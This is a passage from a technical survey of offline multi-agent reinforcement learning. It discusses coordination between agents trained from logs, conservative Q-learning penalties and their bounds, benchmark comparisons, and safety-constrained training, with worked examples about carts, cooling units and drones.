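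Jiang and Lu added both corrections to BCQ, the offline method from the previous section, and tested it on simulated robots whose joints belonged to different agents. The normalised score rose from 28.8 to 54.4 on Walker, from 18.0 to 43.1 on Hopper and from 51.5 to 60.5 on Ant. The rise on HalfCheetah, from 13.4 to 17.6, was within the variation between runs. In StarCraft battles, the gains were largest on logs from random or mediocre behaviour policies. There was little to gain on expert logs, in which the partners already behaved consistently.

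An outside test of the corrected method gave mixed results. Ma and Wu (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate from Offline Datasets with Uncoordinated Behavior Policies*, built logs in which some parts of a robot followed an expert policy while others followed a mediocre one. The method beat independent BCQ on all three robots, averaging a reward of 1,364 on Hopper against BCQ's 403. But on four StarCraft maps it won only 0% to 6% of battles, and on one of these maps independent BCQ won 58%. Ma and Wu argue that the method assumes each agent sees the full state, whereas StarCraft agents see only part of it.

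Ma and Wu's own method addresses a related problem, assigning blame. In their example, one agent moves a robot sideways on a grid and another moves it up and down. If the second agent drives the robot over the edge, the log also records the penalty against whatever the first agent did at that moment. Their method compares the joint value of an agent's action with the value if that agent had done nothing, and averages the difference over cases in which some of its partners also do nothing. This raised the Hopper reward to 3,078. For logs in which all parts had followed an expert, it reached only 2,428 on Hopper, compared with 3,624 for a single controller trained on the same data. The comparison also needs a neutral action. Zero motor force works in the simulator, but switching off a cooling unit has consequences of its own.

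### Training the agents to settle on one strategy

Matsunaga and colleagues' method, AlberDICE, trains one agent at a time against the current policies of the others. It selects records in which the partners acted as their current policies would, and penalises joint actions that are rare in the log. Suppose the second cart currently favours the left. In most of the selected records, both carts are then on the left, so the first cart learns to keep left, which in turn strengthens the second cart's preference.

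Matsunaga and colleagues tested this in a simulated version of the aisle problem, in which two agents start on a narrow bridge and one must back out to let the other cross. The log contained optimal crossings in both orders, with a mean return of −1.26. AlberDICE reached −1.27 and independent copying reached −2.21. With an equal number of random episodes added to the log, AlberDICE reached −1.29 and copying fell to −5.88.

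The advantage was smaller in a warehouse simulation. With six robots and narrow passages, AlberDICE scored 9.65 and copying scored 8.90. In a smaller warehouse with wide passages, a method that trained each robot independently scored slightly higher than AlberDICE with both four and six robots. Coordination training therefore matters most where the agents obstruct one another.

In one StarCraft battle scenario, AlberDICE chose joint actions outside the log's usual range 4.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the method of Yang and colleagues. Copying the logged behavior did so only 0.1% of the time but won 48% of battles, compared with 67% for AlberDICE, so staying with recorded combinations was not enough to perform well. Matsunaga and colleagues also prove that AlberDICE converges to policies that no agent can improve by changing alone, but these may not be the best for the team.

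Barde and colleagues instead let the agents practise together in a simulator learned from the log. The simulator consists of several neural networks that predict the next state and reward, and each practice run starts from a recorded situation. The run stops when the networks' predictions differ too much, and smaller differences reduce the reward. The agents achieved a perfect score of 1 on all the logs of the direction game, including the one on which copying scored 0.

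The model-based method also did well with a simulated two-joint arm whose log mixed data from experts that bent it clockwise and experts that bent it anticlockwise. When only one of the two agents could see the target, the model-based method scored 1.00, compared with 0.84 for copying and 0.80 for the best of the other methods.

The results were weaker when the log came from a controller with more information than the new agents had. The logs for the four-legged Ant robot came from a single controller that sensed the whole body. Barde and colleagues gave each leg to a separate agent, and only one of the four could sense the body's movement. On a mediocre log, their method scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.22, but the log itself averaged 0.80. On the expert log, their method scored 0.18, compared with 1.17 for the log. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the expert data,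 which made the learned model less reliable. The carts' log would be difficult for the same reason. A model trained on a log without collisions may not predict one, so the carts would depend on the penalty for disagreement between the networks.

Sequence models, which predict actions one after another, can represent how the carts' choices depend on each other. The model predicts the first cart's side, then uses that to predict the second's. In operation, though, the second cart must know what the first has chosen. One approach trains such a model as a central teacher, then trains a separate student for each agent to copy its part. This brings back the original problem, because each student learns only that its own cart goes left half the time. In the comparison by Matsunaga and colleagues, the students scored worse than simple copying on the bridge with the optimal log (−4.31) and in all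 six warehouse tests.

### Coordination at execution time

Recent methods use generative models, which can reproduce several distinct strategies instead of averaging them. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (Lee, Xu and Zhang, 2026) argues that choosing among these strategies during training discards the alternatives too early. In its method, SCOUT, each agent learns to imitate its logged actions and separately learns a value estimate. During operation, the agents don't communicate. Each generates several candidate actions, adjusts them in small steps towards higher estimated value while keeping them apart, and takes the best one.

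In a two-agent test, one strategy earned a reward of 4 and an incompatible one earned 2. A recent method that combined imitation and value during training settled between the two, while SCOUT moved towards the better strategy in five steps. SCOUT was not the best method on every log, but it averaged a reward of 16.1 over 12 StarCraft logs, compared with 15.2 for the best alternative and 11.2 for plain copying. Over 12 logs from simulated robots, it averaged 82.1 against 76.4.

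The theory shows where the approach may fail. Lee and colleagues bound the loss compared with ideal joint behaviour by two terms. One shrinks as the agents take more adjustment steps. The other is 4δ, where δ is the largest gap between the true joint value and the sum of the agents' individual values. For the two carts, δ is at least 5.5, so the second term is at least 22, twice the difference between passing and colliding, and the bound guarantees nothing. The two strategies in the test also had different rewards, so both agents had a reason to prefer the same one, whereas the carts' conventions are equally good. Lee and colleagues write that the coordination comes from training and is not created during operation.

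The best number of adjustment steps varied between tasks, and the paper suggests choosing it in a small trial at deployment. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical plant it would mean running the equipment with different degrees of departure from past practice.

### Partners and messages missing from the logs

All of these experiments tested agents that had trained for the same task and were replaced together. Real systems often have other participants. Suppose the carts have all learned to keep left, and they meet a human driver who keeps right 90% of the time. Their average reward with this driver is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9. A test with carts alone would not reveal the problem, because the carts pass one another perfectly.

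Barde and colleagues describe research on ad hoc coordination, in which an agent must work with teammates it has not trained with. Some methods use recordings of the teammates to steer training towards their conventions, and another learns a model of a teammate and trains against it. These methods need recordings of the teammate and assume its behaviour is fixed, but human drivers and operators may change their behaviour in response to the new controller. For example, drivers who used to overtake slow, hesitant carts may behave differently around faster ones, and the old log contains no data on how they would behave.

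An older controller left in place is easier to predict, and its presence reverses some of the advice above. If unit 2 in Jiang and Lu's game keeps its old controller, it will still use A only 40% of the time, so the recorded frequencies are correct and unit 1 should choose A, for an average of 3.4. Jiang and Lu's correction would lead unit 1 to choose B, for an average of 3.0, because it assumes that unit 2 will improve, which it will not. A best response to logged partners is also appropriate here, as long as the old controller reacts to the new policy as it did to the old one. Engineers therefore need to decide before training which controllers will remain, and to treat those as part of the environment.

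Communication can replace a fixed convention, but then safety depends on the network. Suppose one cart picks a side at random and announces it, and the other matches it. They always pass if every message arrives. If a fraction q of messages is lost and the receiver then guesses, the average reward is 1 − 5.5q, which falls below zero once about 18% are lost. A default of keeping left when no message arrives does not help, because the sender can't detect the loss and still keeps right half the time. Carts with separate guards that swerve without coordinating can collide in the same way. Stopping is a better response if it is safe whatever the other cart does.

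The receiver gets no such warning when a message is late, unless the message carries a time stamp. If the sender changes sides between encounters 10% of the time and the receiver acts on the previous announcement, the carts collide in 10% of encounters and average −0.1. If the sender picks a side at random each time, the old message is useless and the average returns to −4.5.

The tests with the Ant robot give some idea of how much missing information can reduce performance. On the mediocre-quality log, one method that trains agents independently scored 1.10 when every agent sensed the whole robot, but only 0.06 when each sensed its own leg and just one sensed the body. The model-based method's score fell from 1.29 to 0.54. These agents had trained without the missing readings from the start, whereas agents that lose a connection in operation may never have trained without it.

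Logs can hide this risk if the operator's database fills in late messages and aligns all the records by time. The training data then shows every agent with complete and current information, which the agents may not have in the running system. Engineers can delay or delete messages in a copy of the log so that each policy learns to act without them. But if the original messages all arrived on time, the log still doesn't show how the other agents would have acted if their own messages had been late or missing.

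## Conservative training and what it guarantees

Conservative training reduces a learner's reliance on uncertain estimates for actions that the log barely covers. Some methods lower the Q-values of those actions, so the policy is less likely to choose them. Others keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Researchers developed both approaches for single agents, and both need changes when several agents act together.

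### Lowering the value of poorly recorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known value penalty in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CQL, adds it to the ordinary training loss:

loss = α ( E[Q(s, â)] − E[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

- Q(s, â) is the value of an action â that the learner currently rates highly, whether or not the log contains it. Training minimises the loss, so it pushes this value down.
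- Q(s, a) is the value of an action a from the log. Because of the minus sign, training pushes it up.
- The squared term is the usual gap between the Q-value of a recorded action and its Bellman target y.
- α sets the strength of the penalty.

The two pushes roughly cancel for an action that is both highly rated and common in the log, while an overrated action missing from the log gets only the downward push. In practice, a smooth version of the maximum, log Σ exp Q(s, a), usually replaces the first average.

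The earlier example of two cooling units shows the effect. There, the estimate of 10 for "both high" was a guess, and the true value was 2. Suppose the log contains the other three joint actions in the proportions below, their targets are correct, and α and the step size are both 1.

| Joint action | Share of log | Start | After 1 update | After 4 updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
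| Both low | 20% | 4 | 4.20 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
| Low, high | 50% | 7 | 7.45 | 7.37 | 6.75 |
| High, low | 30% | 6 | 6.28 | 6.52 | 6.01 |
| Both high | 0% | 10 | 9.07 | 7.22 | keeps falling |

In the first update, "both high" accounts for 93% of the smooth maximum and never appears in the log, so its value drops by 0.93. After four updates, "low, high" has the highest value. The target for the preceding moment is then 3 + 0.9 × 7.37 = 9.63, close to the correct 9.3, whereas the uncorrected backup gave 12.

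The table also shows that the method can overestimate individual values: "Both low" ends at 4.62, above its true value of 4. Kumar and colleagues prove only that the average value under the policy is too low, not that each value is. If the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp Q, the long-run values here average 6.37, compared with a true average of 6.48. They chose this weaker guarantee because forcing every value below the truth would make the estimates needlessly low.

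The guarantee holds with high probability if α is large enough and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action. More data reduces the α required. The size of the underestimate depends on how far the policy π departs from the behaviour policy β:

D = Σ π(a) [π(a)/β(a) − 1]

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical distance that is zero when the two policies are identical. In the same study, CQL was trained on a mix of expert and random recordings of simulated robots, and it performed worse as the random share grew.

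### Three penalties for several agents

Engineers can apply the CQL penalty to a team in at least three ways:

- **Separate:** α ( E[Qᵢ(oᵢ, âᵢ)] − E[Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ)] ) for each agent i
- **Joint:** α ( E[Q(s, â₁, …, âₙ)] − E[Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ)] )
- **Counterfactual:** α ( Σ λᵢ E[Q(s, a₁, …, âᵢ, …, aₙ)] − E[Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ)] )

With separate penalties, each agent has its own Q-function, which ignores the other agents. This method is simple, but it estimates each agent's values as if its partners would keep behaving as they did in the log.

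The joint penalty treats the team as one large agent. The counterfactual penalty, which Shao and colleagues proposed, also uses a central Q-function, but it replaces only one agent's action at a time and takes the other agents' actions from the log. The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and agents that depart further from the log get more weight.

The joint penalty becomes too pessimistic because its distance from the log multiplies across agents. If the agents acted independently in the log and agent i has distance Dᵢ, then:

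D joint = (1 + D₁)(1 + D₂) … (1 + Dₙ) − 1

D counterfactual = λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂ + … + λₙDₙ

In the earlier example, each cooling unit's new policy picks a speed that the unit used 20% of the time, so π/β is 5 and each Dᵢ is 4. The counterfactual distance is 4 for any number of units, but the joint distance is 24 for two units, 3,124 for five and 9,765,624 for ten. Even when each Dᵢ is only 0.1, the joint distance reaches 1.6 with ten agents and about 116 with fifty.

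Lowering α does not solve this. If one unit changes its action and the other nine follow the log, the joint distance is only 4, so an α small enough to allow changes in all ten units would barely penalise a change in one.

Shao and colleagues derive performance bounds from this difference, assuming that every agent takes every action in every state with probability at least ε. Apart from sampling error, a policy trained with the joint penalty can fall short of the best possible policy by up to α(1/εⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ), and one trained with the counterfactual penalty by up to α(1/ε − 1)/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and ten agents, the bound is about a billion for the joint penalty and 0.9 for the counterfactual penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can fall short by more than 10, so the joint bound is useless.

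Shao and colleagues compared the penalties by training agents to spread out evenly along a line, using 1,000 recordings of an expert team. As they added agents, performance fell steeply with the joint penalty but stayed roughly level with the counterfactual penalty. In StarCraft battles of five units against six, agents trained on an expert log won 1% of battles with the joint penalty and 84% with the counterfactual penalty, but agents that just copied the log won 82%. The counterfactual penalty had a clearer advantage on a log of mixed quality, where agents trained with it won 76% of battles and agents that copied the log won 21%.

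The milder penalty doesn't directly lower the value of joint actions in which two or more agents depart from the log. Suppose the log never has more than one of ten cooling units on high, and three on high would overload the power supply. Changing one unit's action in a recorded moment puts at most two on high, so the penalty never directly lowers the value of having three on high. For continuous actions, Shao and colleagues avoid using such untrained values by improving each agent's policy against its partners' recorded actions. But this is the same best response to logged partners that caused the coordination failures in the previous section.

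### How cautious values can trap a team

Even when the Q-values are suitably cautious, the policy may fail to find the actions with the highest values. With continuous actions, a policy network usually improves by gradient ascent on the Q-value, so it can get stuck at a local maximum.

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*. They trained teams of one to five agents, each with its own CQL penalty, to reach different landmarks on a line without colliding. The improvement over the behaviour policy shrank markedly as the team grew, except in a version of the task without cooperation. Higher learning rates and extra policy updates did not help. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents get stuck at poor local optima, and that a single stuck agent can make the whole team fail.

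Their remedy, OMAR, adds a search to each policy update:

1. The method draws a set of candidate actions at random around a starting point.
2. It looks up the Q-value of each candidate.
3. It moves the centre of the search to a weighted average of the candidates, with weights that grow exponentially with the Q-values.
4. After several rounds, it takes the best action found, c, and trains the policy to maximise (1 − τ) Q(o, π(o)) − τ (π(o) − c)².

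The coefficient τ sets how strongly the policy moves towards c. Suppose a fan's Q-value has a small peak of 5 at a setting of 0.2 and a larger peak of 8 at 0.8. A policy at 0.3 would move to the smaller peak at 0.2. If the candidates 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 have values of 4.5, 4 and 8, the exponential weights move the centre to about 0.77, near the better peak.

OMAR beat plain CQL at every team size in the landmark test. But each agent searches its own Q-function, so when two passing rules are equally good, two carts can settle on different ones. A more thorough search is also more likely to find any overrated action that the penalty missed. When Shao and colleagues tested OMAR on the expert log of a hard StarCraft battle, it won 1% of the time, compared with 60% for copying.

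### Changing only a few agents in each target

Jin and Montana apply conservatism to the Bellman target as well. Their method, SPaCQL, keeps the counterfactual penalty and computes several targets for each recorded moment. One target replaces one agent's next action with the action its new policy would choose, another replaces two agents' actions, and so on up to the whole team.

SPaCQL combines these targets, weighting each in inverse proportion to how much ten separately initialised Q-networks disagree about it. For example, if the disagreement is 0.5 with one agent changed, 1 with two and 2 with three, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%, and the combined target changes about 1.6 agents on average. In tests, SPaCQL favoured changing one agent when trained on logs of random behaviour, and put more weight on changing two or three when trained on expert logs.

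Jin and Montana's bound on the error in a policy's estimated value includes a term equal to the sum of the agents' departures from the log multiplied by 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 360 when γ = 0.9. With rewards between −1 and 1, true values lie between −10 and 10, so the bound gives little information once the departures total more than about 0.06, on a scale where one agent can contribute up to 1. Coordination in the log adds another term, which by itself is 180 for the two carts, whose sides always matched. The theory is more useful for comparing training methods than for certifying a controller.

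SPaCQL had the highest average score on ten of 16 datasets from simulated games and robots, including all eight with random or early-training behaviour. In one pursuit game with random data, it scored 94.3, against 68.0 for the counterfactual penalty. It did less well when the logs already showed good coordination, scoring 111.9 on the expert log of another task, compared with 136.4 for a method based on generative models.

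### Staying close to the behaviour policy

The simplest behaviour constraint is behaviour cloning, in which the policy just imitates the recorded actions. A common compromise is to train the policy to raise the Q-value while also penalising its distance from the recorded action:

loss = −w Q(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

A small w gives near-imitation, and a large w gives the Q-values more influence.

Kim and Sycara (2026) argue in *B3C* that this balance is hard to strike with multiple agents. If w is too large, errors about unrecorded joint actions can make the Q-values grow without limit. If engineers lower w to prevent this, the policy does little better than the log. B3C therefore keeps the imitation term and caps the next value in each Bellman target at the highest total reward of any recorded episode. In the cooling example, if the best episode had earned 8, the guess of 10 for "both high"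 would be capped at 8, and the target would be 10.2 instead of 12.

The cap stops runaway growth but does not make the values conservative, because any overestimate below it passes unchanged. The cap can also be very loose, because it is the undiscounted sum of an episode's rewards. With a reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the cap would be 1,000, while the discounted value is about 100.

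Kim and Sycara trained teams of three, six and nine agents with and without the cap. The cap kept the values bounded and made performance more consistent, whereas without it the values diverged, and did so faster in larger teams. Combined with a flexible central Q-function, B3C had the best results on most of the simulated-robot datasets. But on one log that mixed expert and weaker recordings, it scored 1,103, below the log's own average of 2,486. A lower cap improved that result, but Kim and Sycara offer no theory for choosing the cap.

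The table gives average scores for three simulated agents that must cover three landmarks without colliding. Random behaviour scores 0 and the expert policy scores 100. The first three rows come from Shao and colleagues, the fourth from Jin and Montana, and the rest from Kim and Sycara.

| Method | Expert log | Medium log | Early-training log | Random log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CQL penalty | 12.2 | 14.3 | 25.5 | 45.6 |
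| OMAR | 114.9 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 34.4 |
| Counterfactual penalty | 112.0 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| SPaCQL | 111.9 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Imitation term, earlier published result | 108.3 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| Imitation term, retuned | 100.6 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 72.6 |
| B3C | 102.3 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 73.3 |

Retuning the imitation method raised its score on the random log from 9.8 to 72.6, almost as high as B3C's. Settings can therefore matter more than the algorithm. An operator without a simulator would have no test scores to guide the choice of settings.

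Some methods never use unrecorded actions when they compute values. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* that this is too restrictive, because the best action may be missing from the log. Their method also considers joint actions within a small distance of recorded ones. They show that a network's estimates can be reliable there if the true values change smoothly. That condition may not hold in a plant, for instance where opening a valve slightly further triggers a shutdown.

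*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of turning Q-values into policies across 16,384 training runs. Weighted imitation, which copies all recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones, was more reliable than maximising the Q-value with an imitation term. The latter sometimes failed badly after small departures from the log. How the method combined the agents' values also mattered a great deal. The rule for learning the values mattered less, though the study did not include explicit penalties such as CQL. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in their test tasks depended only weakly on one another. Weighted imitation also leaves the two-cart problem unsolved.

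### What the guarantees leave out

The strongest results described here give a cautious estimate of average reward, or a limit on how much worse a new policy can perform than the behaviour policy or the best policy. These guarantees require conditions that operating logs often fail to meet. For example, the fixed rule that always opened a valve at 27 degrees makes ε zero, which makes Shao and colleagues' bound infinite. Pan and colleagues' guarantee compares policies in a model built from the recorded transitions, so it does not cover differences between the plant and its log. Jin and Montana write that "complete theoretical safety guarantees are pending analysis" for SPaCQL.

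A cautious estimate of reward also doesn't ensure that a policy avoids harm. Suppose the behaviour policy saves 5 units of energy a day without accidents. A new policy saves 10, but each day it has a 0.1% chance of an accident, which the reward penalises by 2,000 units. Its average reward is 10 − 2 = 8, so it counts as an improvement. If the reward measures only energy, the accident isn't penalised at all. Training with explicit safety costs, covered in the next section, is meant to correct this.

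Conservative training can reinforce dangerous habits because it treats common actions as well understood, whether or not they are safe. If operators routinely silenced an alarm and kept a pump running, the log contains many examples of that choice. Behaviour cloning copies it, and the CQL penalty lowers its estimated value little or not at all.

Even a policy that stays close to recorded actions may lead the system into unrecorded states. Kumar and colleagues point out that CQL trains only on states from the log, but the finished policy may encounter others. For example, ten cooling units might each run slightly slower than usual, at speeds that are all common in the log. Over several hours, the building could become warmer than it ever was during recording. If a policy has a 1% chance of leaving the recorded states at each step, it has a 63% chance of leaving them within 100 steps. Once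 it has left them, the log contains no examples of how to recover.

Shao and colleagues themselves advise running such policies under human supervision and limiting the actions available to them.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most evidence that one conservative method is better than another comes from a few simulated tasks, and the comparisons have often been poor. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five prominent papers. All five compared their new method with a multi-agent version of CQL, but they used the same name for quite different algorithms and often gave few details. No StarCraft battle appeared in all five papers. Four of the papers used five training runs per result, and the other did not report the number.

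Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines on 47 of the original datasets, with ten runs each and the same settings within each family of tasks. The baselines were behaviour cloning, independent agents with a CQL penalty, independent agents with an imitation term, and agents with a central Q-function and a CQL penalty. On 35 of the 47 datasets, the best baseline matched or beat the highest published result.

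This suggests that elaborate additions often contributed little. It does not show that conservative training is useless, because three of the four baselines are conservative and the fourth is pure imitation. It also casts some doubt on the very low published scores for multi-agent CQL, which may partly reflect weak implementations.

In another of their experiments, on one StarCraft log, QMIX with a CQL penalty beat behaviour cloning during the first half of training, then deteriorated and finished behind it. An operator who has only the log cannot see when performance peaks and stop training there, as a researcher with a simulator can.

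Later evaluations have added more tasks, but many of the weaknesses remain. *Oryx* (2025), which introduced a sequence model for large teams, reported matching or beating the best earlier results on 34 StarCraft datasets (79% of those tested), 14 of 16 simulated-robot datasets and all six from a simulated warehouse. The method's developers again made the comparison themselves. The SPaCQL and B3C papers, both presented at 2026 conferences, each claim the best results on the same three particle games, but neither compares its method with the other. On the 12 datasets they share, B3C's average score is higher on seven and SPaCQL's on five. Kim and Sycara list OMAR's score on the random landmark log as 6.9, whereas the two other papers list 34.4. Another method in the same row has the same score and margin of error as OMAR, so the 6.9 may be a copying mistake.

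The data still comes mostly from simulators. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on StarCraft and simulated robots. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses new datasets recorded from agents that had learned online in simulated tasks. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) adapts single-robot recordings by dividing control among several agents. It finds that behaviour cloning works well on expert logs of two robots but much worse on random logs. Hu and colleagues add that many datasets come from fixed or hand-designed policies and may contain too few situations where coordination matters most.

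Researchers also struggle to repeat old experiments. Formanek and colleagues could not obtain several datasets they wanted because links were broken or nobody had published the data. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that most offline datasets cannot be regenerated once the simulator's code changes. Their software library hosts 338 reproducible datasets, with public scripts for regenerating a widely used robot collection.

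The robot tasks in *GCMRBench* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to industrial use. The benchmark has 22 simulated two-arm tasks and 56 datasets, some guided by human experts. It measures whether the robots complete a task, not how many points they collect. In a lifting task, behaviour cloning succeeded every time after training on good data but only 42% of the time after training on medium-quality data, compared with 48% for the best conservative method. In a stacking task with human-guided data, cloning succeeded 83% of the time and the two more advanced methods 76% and 40%, with large differences between runs. Success rates also fluctuated during training and fell after their peak. Li and colleagues also ran some of the trained policies on real arms, but their short paper gives no success rates for these.

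## Training under explicit safety constraints

Conservative training limits the damage from bad value estimates, but it treats an accident only as a low reward. Constrained training records safety violations separately from the reward and limits how much violation a policy may cause.

### A budget for violations

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost function to the states, actions, transitions and reward described earlier. In a server room, for instance, the cost might be 1 for every five minutes above 27 degrees. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the offline problem in the standard way. From a fixed log, the learner must find the policy that solves

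maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

Here R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total cost, κ is the budget, and E is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce.

Many methods turn this into an ordinary learning problem with a Lagrangian, which charges the policy a price λ for each unit of cost above the budget:

E[R] − λ ( E[C] − κ ), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy with the penalty weight λ held fixed and updating the weight by λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − κ)), where η is a step size. The weight rises while E[C] is above the limit κ and falls while it is below.

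Suppose a cooling plant has a cost budget of 10 and two possible policies. The fast policy earns a reward of 10 with an average cost of 30, and the careful one earns 6 with an average cost of 5. When λ is zero, the learner chooses the fast policy. With η = 0.005, λ then rises to 0.1 and then 0.2, where the fast policy scores 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 and the careful one scores 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7. The learner switches to the careful policy, λ gradually falls, and below 0.16 the learner switches back. In theory, the best solution is to run the fast policy in a randomly chosen 20% of episodes, which gives an average cost of exactly 10 and an average reward of 6.8.

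### Why logs make costs hard to judge

An online learner can measure the expected cost, E[C], by running the policy. An offline learner has to estimate it, usually with a second Q-function that predicts future cost and is also prone to extrapolation error. An unrecorded action looks attractive if its reward is overestimated and safe if its cost is underestimated. A policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost will tend to select actions with both errors.

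If the log contains only data from the careful policy, the learner might estimate the fast policy's cost at 8. That estimate is within the budget, so λ falls to zero and the learner chooses the fast policy, whose true cost is three times the budget. The opposite error is less dangerous, but the learner may reject a safe policy if, for example, it estimates the careful policy's cost at 12.

If the CQL penalty from the previous section were applied unchanged to a cost estimate, it would make actions with little logged data look safer, so a cautious learner has to raise their predicted costs instead. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes another common safeguard, which limits the policy's distance from the behaviour policy as well as its expected cost. The distance limit helps only to the extent that the behaviour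 policy was safe.

### What an average budget permits

A constraint on average cost does not distinguish a policy that has a cost of 10 in every episode from one that has zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth. Both average 10, so both meet a budget of 10. An operator would not regard them as equally safe if a cost of 10 means a slightly warm room and a cost of 1,000 means a burnt-out compressor.

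The first policy is also hard to recognise from data. Even if the log contained 50 episodes of that policy, there would be a 61% chance that none included the bad outcome, and the estimated cost would then be zero.

In a paper for the 2025 conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Zhang, So and colleagues object to this formulation for teams of robots. They define safety as zero constraint violation, and report that many multi-agent algorithms built for CMDPs train unstably under that definition. One possible reason is that, when κ = 0, the Lagrangian's term E[C] − κ can never be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. They instead use the "epigraph form" of the problem, which adds a variable as an upper limit on the team's task cost and minimises that limit. They prove that each robot can solve its part of the problem separately.

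### Planning for the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a less absolute response. It averages only the worst outcomes, those in the lowest fraction ξ of the distribution:

CVaR = (1/ξ) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 0 to ξ

F⁻¹(u) is the u-th quantile of the return, the value that the return stays below with probability u. When ξ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. The policy that fails once in 100 episodes has an average cost of 1,000/15, or about 67, over the worst 15% of episodes, and 1,000 over the worst 1%. A limit of 10 on either figure would rule the policy out.

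*Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) combines CVaR with the CQL penalty. Instead of one average return for each action, the method estimates several quantiles covering only the lowest 15% of outcomes. It applies the penalty to every quantile, then picks the action with the highest mean across them. The centralised version calculates each team quantile as a sum of the agents' contributions, so, like the plain sum, it cannot represent cases where one agent's choice is dangerous only in combination with another's.

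They tested the method on simulated drones that collect data from ground sensors on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The drones had to keep the data fresh while the sensors used little transmission power. Each time step with a drone inside a risky block of 5 by 4 cells in the middle carried a 10% chance of a penalty. The learner received 6% of the transitions logged from drones that had learned online. The table gives the results for three drones and 15 sensors over 100 test episodes, with returns in thousands.

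| Training method | Average return | Average of worst 15% | Time steps with a drone in the risky area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard online learning | −1.56 | −1.96 | 11.8% |
| Offline, CQL penalty only | −3.85 | −4.47 | 17.7% |
| Offline, CQL penalty and quantiles, ξ = 1 | −1.40 | −2.18 | 8.6% |
| Offline, CQL penalty and quantiles, ξ = 0.15 | −1.36 | −1.85 | 5.8% |

Focusing on the worst outcomes reduced the drones' time in the risky area by about a third compared with the same method at ξ = 1, without lowering average return. When the drones trained independently, however, the risk-sensitive policies had lower average returns than the risk-neutral ones.

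Eldeeb and colleagues set no safety budget, and a drone was still in the risky area in about one of every 17 time steps. Their drones also observe the full state, while separate controllers in a plant usually do not. If a rare failure is missing from the log, the estimated worst 15% of outcomes will look harmless.

### How often single-agent methods stay within budget

The best evidence on how well constrained offline training works comes from single-agent experiments. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced DSRL, a collection of 38 simulated tasks with recorded costs. The tasks include steering a vehicle around obstacles, running below a speed limit, and driving in traffic. For each task, they trained expert policies under various cost limits, recorded the policies' behaviour, and removed near-duplicate episodes. The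 resulting log is much more informative than a typical operating log because it covers many combinations of reward and cost.

For each of the seven methods compared, the table shows the number of tasks on which its average cost was below the budget. A reward of 1 corresponds to the highest return recorded for the task.

| Method | Approach | Tasks within budget | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
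| BC-Safe | Copies only the episodes that met the budget | 31 of 38 | 0.34 |
| CDT | Sequence model with a target reward and a target cost | 21 | 0.54 |
| CPQ | Q-learning with a cost constraint | 20 | 0.20 |
| BEAR-Lag | Offline Q-learning with a Lagrangian | 14 | 0.32 |
| BCQ-Lag | Offline Q-learning with a Lagrangian | 8 | 0.56 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded data | 8 | 0.46 |
| BC-All | Copies every episode | 7 | 0.49 |

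The simplest safety measure is to delete the unsafe episodes and train the controller to imitate the rest. This method stayed within the cost budget most often, but its reward was about a third lower than CDT's, and on two tasks its cost was still more than three times the budget. Small imitation errors can lead the controller into situations that never occurred in the safe episodes.

CPQ's 20 successes include all nine driving tasks, but its reward was slightly negative on each, so the car accomplished almost nothing. On a button-pressing task, the same method exceeded its budget more than twelvefold. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in the cost estimates. Even a small error in a cost estimate can put a policy over the limit, whereas an error of that size in a reward estimate rarely matters much.

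These counts make the methods look better than they are, for two reasons. Each average combines three budgets, three training runs per budget and 20 test episodes per run, so a policy could exceed the strictest budget and still pass overall. Liu and colleagues also tuned each method's settings in the simulator to measure it at its best, which an operator with only logged data cannot do.

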